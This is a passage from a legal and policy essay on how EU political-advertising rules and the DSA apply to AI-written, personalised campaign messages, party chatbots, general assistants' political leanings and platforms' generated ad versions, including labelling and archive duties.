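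The word still appears in recital 6, which describes targeting as usually involving tailored content. The legislators therefore regarded tailoring as a usual part of targeting but not as part of its definition. Both readings are consistent with that. In any case, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a rule that the article does not contain.

The negotiators also made the rules for data much stricter, so the choice between the two readings matters much more than it would have under the 2021 proposal. The proposal restricted only special-category data, and it allowed even that with explicit consent, or when a political non-profit body used it under the GDPR's exception for such organisations. A party using ordinary data such as age and district would have had to keep records and explain its targeting, but would have had no new duty to ask for consent. The final regulation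 requires separate consent to use the same data for any targeting.

Recital 16 gives the narrow reading better support. Its list of the activities that make up political advertising services begins with preparation and placement, but for targeting and ad-delivery techniques it mentions only promotion, publication, delivery and dissemination. Writing a text is preparation, so the omission suggests that the legislators placed targeting at a later stage. Recital 52 also lists selecting content separately from selecting targeting criteria. However, under recital 24, in-house activities can include preparing a message, and those activities matter only for the chapter on targeting. In the tailored mailing, the model also writes the message and the party sends it almost in one step, so it is difficult to treat preparation as finished before targeting starts.

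The duty to disclose AI is similar. Article 19(1)(c) requires an explanation of whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement, but does not mention AI that writes it. The corresponding article of the proposal did not mention AI at all, so the legislators added the subject during the negotiations. ChatGPT appeared before these ended, and the legislators almost certainly knew that a program can write political messages. Their leaving out writing suggests that they saw it as a different activity. The omission is weaker evidence about a text that a model writes *for* a particular person, because on the wide reading the model is then helping to target, and the party would have to disclose it anyway.

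Under Article 2(2), the regulation does not affect the content of political advertisements. This adds little here, because Article 18 would only require the party to ask tenants before using their data to decide what to say to them. The party could send the same words to everyone without asking. Article 2(2) would matter more if an authority tried to use the regulation against a text because it was too persuasive or made different promises to different people.

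The wide reading is better where personal data determine the substance of each message and the party sends that message to a particular person. The narrow reading remains arguable, particularly for a text on a page anyone can open. Under the narrow reading, the party would still have to follow data-protection law, since the GDPR also applies to using personal data for writing, but it would not need the separate consent required specifically for political advertising.

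### Better wording and wider circulation

The tailored mailing might also be an ad-delivery technique. Article 3(12) defines this as an optimisation technique that increases "the circulation, reach or visibility" of a political advertisement through automated processing of personal data, and that can be used to deliver the advertisement only to a specific person or group.

A language model that makes an email more persuasive optimises its effect on the people who read it, but the definition does not include persuasiveness. The email still goes to the same 100,000 inboxes, so its circulation and reach stay the same, and it is no more visible in the list of unread messages.

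Wording can affect circulation indirectly. The model might write a subject line that makes more people open the email, or a paragraph that readers want to forward. If it uses personal data to do this, a lawyer could argue that the party is using the data to increase the advertisement's reach. But on that view, almost any good writing based on personal data would be a delivery technique, which stretches a definition that legislators designed for automated distribution. Recital 6 gives the example of publishers and very large platforms that use algorithms to deliver advertisements to an audience.

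Automated testing comes closer to meeting Article 3(12), depending on what the software does with the results. Suppose the party sends each of ten versions of its email to 1,000 subscribers. Version seven gets the most clicks, so the software sends it to the remaining 90,000. The software has processed records of what people clicked to increase that version's circulation from 1,000 to 91,000. If those records relate to identifiable people, most of the elements of Article 3(12) are met.

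The last element is doubtful because the winning version went to all the remaining recipients. A party could argue that such a test cannot serve to deliver an advertisement only to a specific group. That argument fails if the software learns that version seven works with older owners and version three with young tenants, and then sends each group its version, because it is then using personal data to increase each version's circulation within a particular group. Article 18 would apply even if a human copywriter wrote all ten versions.

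A system that counts only the total clicks for each version, without recording who clicked, would be further from the definition of an ad-delivery technique. The party could use those totals to improve its general text. Software that generates a new version for each person and learns from every reaction is harder to classify. Each version goes out once, so none of them gains circulation, unless "the advertisement" means the campaign's shared message. That narrow reading helps the party under the definition of targeting, but it could hurt the party here, because software that uses people's reactions to spread the shared message further may be an ad-delivery technique.

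### Who will settle the question

The European Commission published its *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) on 8 October 2025, two days before the regulation applied in full. According to the Commission, they deal mainly with identifying political advertising and with the duties of transparency and care. The consultation draft explicitly left Articles 18 and 19 to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. Article 22(2) of the regulation tasks the Board with preparing guidelines for those authorities.

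The Board held an online hearing on 27 March 2026 to help it draft them. In its discussion paper, the EDPB (2026) asked how companies usually approach "the distinction between permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling". The phrase implies that some personalisation is lawful but leaves unclear whether personalisation means choosing the audience, writing the text or both.

The hearing drew 232 participants, including platforms, publishers, advertising companies, researchers and six representatives of parties or campaigns. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) records that contributors consistently found it unclear which processing is permissible. Several warned that interests, demographic traits and behaviour can reveal sensitive characteristics even when nobody processes special-category data directly. Speakers also said that political targeting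 increasingly uses personal values, and personality traits that companies infer from people's writing style or shopping habits. Such traits can serve as instructions to a language model for what to write, so this part of the discussion is directly relevant to the tailored mailing.

Participants spent more time on the difference between targeting and delivery, especially for IP addresses, which identify a device's internet connection. A website needs the IP address to send anything, but the address also gives a rough location. Many contributors wanted the Board to keep targeting and delivery separate. Some accepted the use of IP addresses for delivery and approximate location, while others feared that companies would use them to get around Article 18. If the Board decides that using an address only for delivery does not make an advertisement targeted, the random mailing will be safe even outside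 the newsletter exception. Otherwise, a party would need their consent to send varied texts to a list of non-subscribers, however little it knew about them.

The discussion of AI was about distribution. One suggestion was to tell people what the AI did, such as ranking users, predicting engagement, managing frequency or excluding users, but the examples did not include writing the message. A speaker also cited internal research in which transparency barely changed people's views, and concluded that transparency does not undo the effects of microtargeting.

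In the meantime, many companies have avoided the problem. Contributors reported that platforms and publishers had cut back political advertising or stopped selling it, because consent systems cost too much and no widely available tool collects separate consent for political advertising. Others now deliver political advertisements without personal data. For a party with a language model, the equivalent is the uniform or the random mailing. If personal data add as little to persuasion as the large British experiment suggests, the party loses very little by not using them.

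The Board included the guidelines in its work programme for 2024 and 2025, according to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on political advertising* (2026), but had apparently still not published them by early December 2026. On 17 September it did address two related subjects, putting guidelines on GDPR fines out for consultation (Hunton, *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on GDPR Fines and Other Corrective Powers*, 2026) and adopting guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together.

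The Board's guidelines on the DSA say that the ban on targeting people by sensitive data holds even when a company could invoke an exception under the GDPR, according to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The same position appears in Recital 77 for political advertising, so the Board will probably not soften that condition. Hunton's account does not mention whether a text written for one person is a separate advertisement.

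Guidelines from the Board would influence national authorities, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of Article 3(11), and a case could take years to reach it. The Commission could act sooner on disclosure. Article 19(5) lets it add items to the list of required information in response to new technology, so it could require parties to say that a model wrote the message. But Article 19 applies only where someone uses a targeting or ad-delivery technique, so the new requirement would not cover the random mailing or, on the narrow reading, the tailored one. To reach both, the Commission could use its similar power over the transparency notice, which accompanies political advertisements whether or not they are targeted.

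## A campaign chatbot that talks with each voter

A party chooses who gets a mailing and when, but it has to wait for voters to start a conversation with a chatbot on its website. Bernews' *PLP Releases AI Policy Chatbot* (2025) reports that Bermuda's Progressive Labour Party put one online in February 2025, during a general election campaign. The party had trained it on its platform and record, and warned that it could make mistakes. According to The Citizen, the youth wing of Tanzania's ruling party, Chama Cha Mapinduzi, launched a chatbot before the October 2025 election to answer questions about the party's manifesto.

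In the United States, some campaigns start the conversation with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections gave vendors their speeches and press releases, which a language model used to answer voters by text message. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over three million texts and got over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 85 texts. If a party in the EU used personal data to choose whom to text, that would be targeting and would require each person's explicit consent. It is harder to say whether a chatbot on a party's website counts as targeting, because the voter starts the conversation.

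### Whether a reply is a political advertisement

Article 3(2) of the European Union's regulation covers preparing or spreading a message, normally for payment, through an organization's in-house activities, or as part of a political advertising campaign. The message must also either come from a political actor (such as a party or candidate) or someone acting for one, or be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law-making process.

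A party's chatbot meets the first condition, so it doesn't matter whether a particular reply could change anyone's vote. Even a reply that gives the date of a public meeting counts. The condition excludes only a political actor's purely private or purely commercial messages. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a party advertising a job. In the same conversation, the definition would therefore cover a chatbot's answer about rents but not its answer about a vacancy at party headquarters.

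Whether a reply to one person is an "advertisement" is less clear. Article 3(3) requires an instance of political advertising that someone has "published, delivered or disseminated", and a reply on a voter's screen has at least been delivered. Recital 48 supports this reading because it exempts electronic messages and telephone calls from the transparency rules if no political advertising service is involved. That exemption would hardly be necessary if private exchanges could never be political advertising.

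This classification has few consequences for a party that does everything itself, because only the chapter on targeting applies to in-house activities, and only if the party uses a targeting or ad-delivery technique. Calabrese (2026), in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, quotes the Commission's final guidelines, which state the same rule. Liberties (2025), a civil liberties organisation, found the draft's wording on in-house activities unclear, but also understood that a party's unpaid posts remain political advertising and that only certain duties apply to them.

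More duties apply if the party hires a vendor. A firm that writes the chatbot's instructions and trains it to canvass directly influences the message, so it provides a political advertising service and must keep records. The company that supplies the underlying language model is harder to classify. Recital 39 lists computer services among the "ancillary" services that are exempt from the rules, but only if they have no direct influence on the content, and the model composes every sentence. But the developer may not know that a party is using the model, which the draft guidance treats as typical of an ancillary service. A developer that sells every customer the same model would probably be exempt.

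The same chatbot reply may or may not need a label, depending on who publishes it. A party that runs the chat on its own website doesn't need to label the replies, because it isn't buying a publishing service. A vendor that runs the chat and sends out the replies for a fee is probably a publisher, and would then have to label them.

### Whether answering a voter is targeting

On a very literal reading of the definition, every chatbot reply is targeted, because it goes only to the person who asked. But the voter chose which party to ask, and anyone else could have asked the same question. Few people would call it targeting if someone asked about rents at a party's street stall and was told about rents. A chatbot that only answers questions also doesn't sort voters or choose when to approach them, which are the practices recital 74 warns about.

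One way to distinguish targeting from answering a question is to check whether two voters who type the same question get different answers because of the data the system has about them. Suppose both ask what the party would do about heating costs. If both get the relevant passage of the manifesto, the chatbot has only answered a question. But if one mentioned earlier that she is a pensioner living alone, and the chatbot tells her about a winter allowance and the other voter about insulation grants, it is using personal data to decide what each of them hears.

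The wide reading of the regulation treats each text as a separate advertisement, so the chatbot's answer to the pensioner could count as targeting. The case is weaker than for the tailored mailing, because she contacted the party and may have mentioned her circumstances to get a more useful answer. The newsletter exception, which is the best evidence for the wide reading, also gives little support for applying it to website visitors.

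A party is more clearly targeting a voter when it uses her conversation with its chatbot to decide what to send her later. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), American campaign bots gather data on what each voter wants, and campaigns use it to shape later messages. If a party in the EU stored the pensioner's remarks and emailed her about the winter allowance a week later, it would be using personal data to choose both the recipient and the message. That is targeting on either reading, unless the party sends the email to everyone.

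### When a voter volunteers a political opinion

Suppose a court does treat tailored replies as targeting, and a voter types that she voted Green last time but is now worried about her job. The party has collected this information directly from her, as Article 18 requires, but it does not yet have her consent. Under recital 80, she must agree to the use of her data for political advertising by a clear statement or action, and mentioning her vote in a chat does not meet that requirement.

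The party would have to ask the voter's permission before the chatbot used anything she said about herself. An opening screen could name the party, explain that the chatbot will use personal details from the conversation to choose its arguments, and offer equally prominent yes and no buttons.

The "no" button is awkward to design, because people who refuse are entitled to an equivalent service without political advertising. A news site can show them the same articles without those ads, but nearly everything a party's chatbot produces is political advertising. Recital 81 suggests a more workable solution, an equivalent alternative without the data processing the person refused. The party could offer a version of the chatbot that answers each question separately and ignores what voters say about themselves.

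The voter's remark reveals a political opinion, and the law bans profiling with such data even if she clicked "yes" to consent. The software breaks this rule if it classifies her as a wavering Green voter with economic worries and picks its arguments accordingly. If it replies only with the party's policy on jobs, a lawyer could argue that it has not evaluated her and so has not profiled her.

Nobody could easily check whether the model had evaluated her, so the party would be safer instructing it to answer the question about jobs and disregard the vote. However, models do not always follow such instructions.

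Age can come up in the same way. Once a visitor writes that he is 15, the party is not allowed to target him, even if he agrees to it.

### The same arguments from a general assistant

A voter might hear the same arguments from a general assistant such as ChatGPT. If a campaign pays the assistant's provider to include them, the provider is publishing a message for payment on behalf of a political actor, so the full set of duties would apply, including the label. The provider would also have to ask the campaign to declare that the service is political. In the three months before an election, it could not accept sponsors from outside the EU, except some permanent residents with a right to vote.

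AI companies' own rules have so far discouraged such deals. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying. When the company announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they would not appear near political topics. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allowed ordinary political discussion but banned voter and campaign targeting. The companies can change these policies. A party can also run an openly available model on its own servers, where the developer has little means of stopping it.

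The third possibility is that the assistant favours a party even though nobody has paid for that. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots against established online voting guides. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots recommended one of just two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

The German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung put the 38 statements of an official voting guide to 19 models before the Saxony-Anhalt state election of September 2026. According to Népszava's *Balra húznak az AI modellek*, all but one of the models agreed far more with the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left than with other parties. The exception, xAI's Grok 4.5, agreed most with the liberal FDP. The tests measured which parties the models' answers favoured, not whether they changed any voter's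 mind.

Nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to help them decide before the local elections of May 2026, according to Erikson (2026) in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*. AI summaries of search results also sometimes contained a kind of voting recommendation during German state campaigns, as Spielkamp and Helming (2026) point out in *KI und Demokratie*.

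An unsponsored recommendation probably falls outside the regulation. Because no political actor is behind it, it would be covered only if it were both liable and designed to influence the vote. It may well be liable to do so, but under recital 23 the design must be evident from factors such as the message's content, context and objective, not from its effect alone. A preference that a model picked up from its training data does not meet that test. In addition, users who subscribe are paying for a general assistant, not for a political message.

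If a company deliberately trained its assistant to favour a party, the answers could count as designed to influence the vote. But if nobody outside the company paid for this, it would be an in-house activity, so the assistant would still need no label. A party's own chatbot would need no label for the same reason, though its users at least know whose it is.

### Should unsponsored persuasion count?

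The best argument for including the unsponsored assistant is that its users have the least warning. The regulation is meant to help voters recognise attempts to influence them. People expect a party's chatbot to favour the party, but they may take a general assistant's recommendation as neutral. A slight preference in a widely used assistant could push millions of people the same way, in private conversations that rival parties cannot see or answer. The experiments on political persuasion also showed that models can persuade without a profile of the user.

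The design requirement also gives companies a reason not to check for political bias, because it is hard to prove that a company intended a bias it never measured. Erikson wants governments to regulate chatbot voting advice, and Mila's *Regulating AI Persuasion* proposes applying existing campaign finance rules to chatbots.

Counting every answer that might sway a vote as an advertisement would arguably conflict with freedom of expression, which includes the right to receive political information as well as to spread it. Recital 49 bases both rights on Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and requires any restriction to be proportionate. Under such a rule, an accurate summary of a party's housing plan would be an advertisement, and the AI company would presumably have to name itself as the sponsor. If the ban on foreign sponsors also applied, American-owned assistants could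 not discuss an election in the three months before it, when voters have the most questions. Even without the ban, a company might refuse to discuss politics because that was cheaper than complying.

This is a convincing objection to widening the definition of political advertising. It is much weaker against a duty to test assistants for political bias and publish the results, because that duty would not stop any assistant from answering.

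### What to label and archive after 50,000 conversations

Suppose a vendor runs a party's chatbot for a fee and counts as its publisher. By election day the chatbot has had 50,000 conversations, with six replies in each.

Labelling is the easiest duty to meet. A banner above the chat can identify the party and the election, state that the replies are political advertising and link to the transparency notice. But Article 11 requires the label to stay in place when someone passes the advertisement on, and a voter who copies a paragraph into a group chat does not copy the banner. The vendor could add a short label to every reply, which would be tedious to read but would survive copying.

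The transparency notice must give the amounts paid, the source of the money, the dissemination period and, where feasible, the number of views. If the vendor charged €20,000, each conversation cost 40 cents and each of the 300,000 replies just under 7 cents. One notice for the whole chatbot would be far more informative than a separate notice for each reply, since reporting 7 cents and one view would give the public no useful information. The Commission's draft guidance makes that solution less certain, because it describes advertisements with a common base and different tailoring as a series of linked advertisements rather than a single one.

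The record-keeping is also manageable. Article 9 requires the vendor to keep details of the sponsor, the services, the payments and the election for seven years, but the vendor can record them for a campaign as a whole and does not have to keep the wording. The transparency notice must also be kept for seven years.

The European repository, a public archive of online political advertisements, is more difficult because it is meant to contain the advertisements themselves. Under Article 13, a publisher such as this vendor must upload each one, with its notice, within 72 hours of first publication. The European Commission adopted the technical rules on 9 April 2026 and launched a pilot version on 12 October, but the repository is not yet fully operational. According to the draft guidance, publishers have to upload only once it is. The regulation does not explain what to upload when the advertisement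 is a conversation. The vendor could file one of three things:

| What the vendor files | What it would reveal | What it would expose or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every transcript | Everything the chatbot told voters, including contradictory promises | Voters' political opinions, health and money worries |
| The instructions, source material and model version | What the party wanted the chatbot to argue | Anything the model made up or worded differently |
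| A random sample of transcripts | How the chatbot usually behaved | Rare statements, and the privacy of the voters in the sample |

If the chatbot wrote 600 words in each conversation, its side of the transcripts would total 30 million words. Software could search the transcripts for contradictory promises. Deleting the voters' messages would not be enough to protect their privacy, because the chatbot often repeats what they said, for example when it expresses sympathy for someone's recent cancer diagnosis.

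The instructions contain no voter data, but they do not determine what the model writes. Researchers could put their own questions to the same model, though its developer may well no longer offer it seven years later.

Whether a sample reveals a problem depends on how common the problem is. Suppose the vendor files 500 conversations, or 1% of the total. If the chatbot made a false promise in one of every hundred conversations, the sample would almost certainly include an example. If it did so in one of every thousand, 50 voters would have received the promise, but the sample would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of their conversations. Someone other than the party would also have to draw the sample, since the party could leave out embarrassing conversations.

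The most sensible filing would combine the chatbot's instructions with a random sample of transcripts with personal details removed. The vendor could keep the remaining transcripts briefly in case an authority investigated, then delete them. Keeping all of them for seven years would create a large store of voters' political opinions. That risk already exists in the United States, where, according to CBS News, campaigns can receive full transcripts of their bots' conversations.

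### After the platforms stopped selling political advertisements

Paid political advertising has become much harder to buy in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements there before the regulation applied in full, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both said the new rules created legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. Calabrese notes that TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn do not accept political advertisements either. Even companies that refuse them must ask advertisers whether an advertisement is political, according to the Commission's draft guidance.

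Google's ban largely follows the regulation's definition, but Meta's also covers advertisements on social issues unconnected to an election or a law. Calabrese reports that Facebook froze some civil society organisations' existing campaigns. An organisation might be allowed to ask for donations by name but not to ask people to "support our work on climate change". The platforms have also shut their archives of political advertisements, which makes it harder for researchers to monitor campaigns.

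Campaigns have a reason to turn to websites, chatbots and unpaid posts, because the platforms' advertising bans do not cover them. But nobody appears to have measured such a shift in the EU, and the closed archives make it harder to compare with earlier years. Calabrese found that many organisations felt pushed towards advertising merchandise, which the platforms still allow. These ads are commercial rather than political, but the organisations still pay for them.

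The evidence that campaigns want to influence chatbots without buying advertisements is clearer in the United States. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that Run for Something, a group that supports liberal candidates, built a system called CampSight and believes candidates have great control over what chatbots say about them. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) reports that a consultancy proposed that a Republican candidate publish hundreds of policy pages and regularly check how chatbots described him. It is not known whether his campaign adopted the plan. American campaigns can still buy advertisements on the big platforms, so the EU's rules do not explain their interest in chatbots.

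A party may be able to influence chatbots' answers by publishing pages for them to draw on. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots repeatedly drew on one Democratic candidate's pages because they were detailed and clearly labelled. If a party in the EU paid a consultancy to write such pages, the consultancy would be providing a political advertising service and would have to keep records of it. But a chatbot that repeated the party's arguments to a voter would not have to label them as political advertising, because nobody had paid its provider to repeat them.

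## Generated ad versions on social media platforms

Meta no longer sells political ads in the EU, but it still sells commercial ones, and its software writes or alters many of them. Facebook and Instagram are very large online platforms, so the DSA's advertising rules clearly apply there. It is less clear what those rules require when one ad has thousands or even a million versions.

### What Meta's and Google's tools write

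To have Meta's software write ad text, an advertiser supplies a main text, an image and a link. The software suggests alternatives based on the main text, the advertiser's earlier ads or its business page. In an example from Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" appears with four livelier texts for the same television. The advertiser can read all five before activating the ad, and Meta makes the advertiser responsible for checking them.

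Software then chooses which version each person sees. Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes automatic features that make several variations of an advertisement and show each account the one it is most likely to respond to. Many of these features leave the wording unchanged and instead do things like crop a photograph or generate a new background. "Dynamic description" comes closer to composing a message for one person. According to Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, it fills in the description with product information that each viewer is likely to engage with, though that information comes from the advertiser's own catalogue.

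Other tools tailor ads to groups of people. Swipe Insight's *Meta launches Advantage+ feature to tailor ad copy variations to personas* (2025) describes one that identifies "personas", or types of customer, from an advertiser's account and writes headlines and main text for each. Meta uses the personas only to customise the wording, not for targeting. Since October 2026 advertisers have also been able to attach an age range and a gender to each image or video, as Hutchinson reports in *Meta offers creative targeting for ads* (2026). In one of Meta's examples, a financial company might decide that its retirement-planning videos suit people aged 50 to 65 and its savings videos suit everyone.

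The number of versions is likely to grow. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that Meta first offered to selected advertisers in June 2026, which identifies which ads are doing well and generates new ones from them in the brand's style. Meta also announced that its AI would use a product's title, price, availability and description to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time. PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026) and TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) describe this plan, but neither reports that a model writes new sentences for each viewer.

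Meta's delivery system still chooses among existing advertisements. When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, it narrows tens of millions of them to a shortlist and picks a winner, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs*. Language models read each advertisement and describe the product's brand, colour or style, so that the system can match a new advertisement with people who liked similar ones.

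Meta has software that writes ad versions and software that matches them to people, but its documents do not describe a model writing an ad from scratch for one viewer. However, 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects AI to generate ads "personalized in different ways" for different people.

Google's search advertising also produces many versions of an ad. For a "responsive search ad", an advertiser can supply up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and Google tests combinations of them. If each version shows three headlines and two descriptions, and their order matters, there are 15 × 14 × 13 × 4 × 3 = 32,760 possible versions. Google can also write headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's web page, keywords and existing ads, and fit them to the search. Wording based on the search is closer to contextual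 advertising than to a message written from a profile of the user.

Advertisers do not always see what the tools produce. In June 2026 the American outdoor retailer REI said that Meta had enrolled it in an AI personalisation tool without its knowledge. The tool altered a supplier's photograph, and an image of a deformed bicycle circulated for about a week, according to PPC Land's *REI's AI bike ad fiasco reveals a Meta auto-enrollment setting brands missed* (2026). A false sentence in one of many generated texts would be much harder to notice than the deformed bicycle.

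### Whether each version is an advertisement

Article 3(r) of the DSA defines an advertisement as information "designed to promote the message of a legal or natural person", whether for commercial or other purposes. The information counts as an advertisement only if an online platform presents it on its interface "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". The definition does not require a human author, so generated text can qualify.

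The definition also distinguishes the information from the message it promotes. Two texts for the same broadband contract are different pieces of information, even if they promote the same message, so each could be a separate advertisement. The words about payment are weak evidence against this reading, because an advertiser usually pays for a campaign's views or clicks, not for one particular wording. But those words are probably there mainly to separate paid promotion from ordinary posts, and the advertiser pays to promote whichever version appears.

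The DSA therefore gives somewhat more support than the Political Advertising Regulation for counting versions separately, but neither law specifies how different two versions must be to be counted separately.

### What the viewer learns

Article 26(1) applies to "each specific advertisement presented to each individual recipient". The platform must make clear, in real time, that the item is an advertisement, who the advertiser is, and who paid for it if that was someone else. Under point (d), it must also give viewers meaningful information about "the main parameters used to determine the recipient to whom the advertisement is presented".

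Suppose a pharmacy chain pays to reach every adult in Belgium, and a model writes a different text for each of them based on their browsing. A woman who has been reading about back pain gets a text about painkillers and heat pads, while her neighbour, who has been reading about camping, gets one about insect spray. If the platform follows point (d) literally, it can tell both of them that they see the advertisement because they are adults in Belgium, which is true but does not explain why hers is about heat pads.

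The advertising industry bases its disclosures on the same words. The *DSA Transparency Approach Summary Doc* (2023), from the industry association IAB Europe, refers to the parameters that determine the recipient and notes that platforms often need other companies to supply the data for these disclosures. A company that only writes the text would then have nothing to report.

*Recital 68* is slightly broader. It refers to the parameters for determining "that a specific advertisement is presented" to someone, and it calls for a meaningful explanation of the logic used. If each version is a specific advertisement, those words cover the choice between finished versions. A man of 55 who sees the retirement video should therefore learn that his age was a factor in the choice.

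The recital is less helpful in the pharmacy example, because the woman would have seen the pharmacy's advertisement whatever she had been reading, and her browsing determined only its wording. A lawyer could reply that the platform has no advertisement to present until the model writes the text, so her browsing helped determine which advertisement she saw. That argument fits the recital but requires a broad reading of the article, which concerns how the platform determined the *recipient*.

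Meta separately labels some advertisements "AI info" if its generative tools created or materially edited the image. Viewers can learn from this label how Meta made the image, but not which of their data shaped the text beside it.

### What the bans on profiling cover

Two other provisions forbid platforms to show people advertisements "based on profiling", and neither mentions how the platform determines the recipient. Article 26(3) applies when the profiling uses special-category data. Article 28(2) applies when the profiling uses any of the viewer's personal data and the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor.

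On a broad reading, the bans also cover the wording. The platform inferred from what the woman had read that she has back trouble, which is health data, and then showed her text based on that inference. On this interpretation, that breaks Article 26(3) even though every adult in Belgium saw some advertisement from the pharmacy. On a narrow reading, "based on profiling" describes only the decision to show her an advertisement, which depended on her age and country.

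Recital 68 gives the narrow reading some support, because it uses "based on profiling" for the logic that determines who sees an advertisement. But the ban's purpose favours the broad reading. Recital 69 warns about techniques that match people's interests and may appeal to their vulnerabilities, and a text about someone's illness can do this at least as well as the choice of audience can. The narrow reading would also make the ban easy to avoid, since an advertiser could buy ad space shown to everyone and let the model use the sensitive data afterwards. The broad reading is therefore more convincing, though no court appears to have decided the point.

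If it is right, the pharmacy's text is illegal, but the disclosure the woman receives doesn't let her find that out. She would have to guess from the heat pads, or ask the platform under data-protection law what information it holds about her. An authority could demand the same information, but it would first need a reason to suspect this campaign.

Some personal weaknesses fall outside Article 26(3) on either reading. Duivenvoorde and Goanta point out that companies can infer traits such as impulsiveness or insecurity from people's online activity and exploit those traits. Neither trait is special-category data in itself. A model could therefore tell impulsive adults that an offer ends at midnight and give everyone else a calm description of the product without breaching Article 26(3).

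Minors have more protection, because Article 28(2) covers all personal data. On the broad reading, a platform may not adapt a text on any subject to the browsing history of someone it knows to be 15. A model could presumably still base the text on the subject of the page the teenager is viewing. The platform does not have to collect extra data to identify minors, so teenagers it takes for adults may still receive tailored texts.

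### One campaign with a million texts

Suppose a broadband company wants to sell a two-year contract. It gives a model the price, the terms and a tone of voice, and the model uses each person's age and interests to write them an ad of about 40 words. The platform shows these ads to a million people, 100,000 of whom are over 65. This example goes beyond what Meta documents, but it combines things that Meta's tools already do separately.

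Nearly all the texts are accurate, but some falsely promise that customers can cancel whenever they like, which nobody asked the model to say. This promise appears in 1% of the texts for people over 65 (1,000 texts) and 0.2% of the texts for everyone else (1,800 texts).

Article 39 requires the platform's public archive to include "the content of the advertisement". The law firm Freshfields notes that this covers the name of the product, service or brand and the subject matter. The archive must also include the dates the ad ran, the number of people it reached and, if it was aimed at particular groups, the main parameters used to choose them.

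If the whole campaign counts as one advertisement, the platform might file a single entry with the name of the contract, one typical text and a reach of one million. A researcher would not learn of the false promise from that entry. The platform would find it hard to defend one text in a million as "the content", but the article does not specify how many versions an entry must contain.

If each text is an advertisement, the archive has a million entries, each with a reach of one. A researcher could search them for the word "cancel" and find all 2,800 false promises. But the company wanted to reach everyone, so the entries need not record that the model had each reader's age. The researcher would not learn that older people received the promise five times as often. Meta's personas could go unrecorded in the same way, because they shape the text without serving as targeting criteria.

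Showing people different versions of an ad can harm some of them even when every text is true. A company might offer both a fixed-price contract and a cheaper one that allows price rises. If the model includes the fixed price mainly in texts for people who seem likely to compare offers, the others may pay more without learning that they had a choice. Each text looks harmless by itself, so only a comparison between groups would reveal the pattern.

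The archive can sometimes cover every version of an advertisement without storing each one separately. If an advertisement has six parts, such as a headline, a description and a background, and each part has ten options, there are one million possible versions. The archive could hold the 60 options and the rules for combining them, and a researcher could rebuild any version. This would suit most of Meta's documented tools. The researcher would still have to check combinations, because a headline that announces a half-price sale may be accurate above one product and false above another.

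### What an archive could keep

For freely written texts, the platform could choose between several kinds of archive. In the broadband example, they would contain the following:

| What the archive holds | Number of texts | False promises to over-65s | False promises to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every text | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| The company's brief, the product data and the model version | None | None | None |
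| A random sample | 2,000 | About 2 | About 4 |
| A sample of 10,000 from each age group | 20,000 | About 100 | About 20 |

A large platform could easily store every text, since a million texts of 40 words take up roughly 250 megabytes. A million video clips of five megabytes each would need five terabytes, which a large platform could still store.

Privacy is a greater problem, because the archive is not allowed to contain recipients' personal data. The platform would have to find and remove every remark about a reader's children, street or illness, and software built to do this would miss some.

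Another difficulty is that Article 39(3) requires the archive to leave out the content of any advertisement the platform removes as illegal or as a breach of its own terms, though the archive must record the reasons for the removal. If a platform discovered the 2,800 false promises and took them down, the public could therefore no longer read them in the archive.

Publishing the brief would be easy and might help the company's defence by showing that nobody told the model to promise free cancellation. But like the party chatbot's instructions, the brief would not reveal what the model wrote. Advertisers would also object that a good brief is a trade secret. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform, which included a complaint about the archive duty. The court accepted that advertising transparency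 can interfere with the protection of confidential information, but found the interference justified. A company's instructions to a model may be more sensitive than the information that Article 39 now lists, so the judgment does not settle whether platforms could be required to publish them.

A small random sample would probably reveal the false promise. But it would contain only about 200 texts for people over 65, and the difference between two false promises in those 200 and four in the other 1,800 could easily be due to chance. Equal samples from each age group would make the difference obvious, with 100 false promises against 20. The platform would have to store the age group with each text, and someone would have to choose the groups beforehand. Sampling by age might not reveal that people in poorer districts were shown a different promise.

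The platform could publish grouped samples and keep all the texts for a limited time so researchers can examine them in private. Article 40 of the DSA already lets vetted researchers request unpublished data to study risks to society, but they can only get what the platform has kept. Article 39 does not clearly require the platform to keep every version.

### What the European Commission has required so far

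The Commission's decisions on ad archives have concerned more basic faults. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including keeping an archive that lacked important information, such as the content and topic of ads and who had paid for them.

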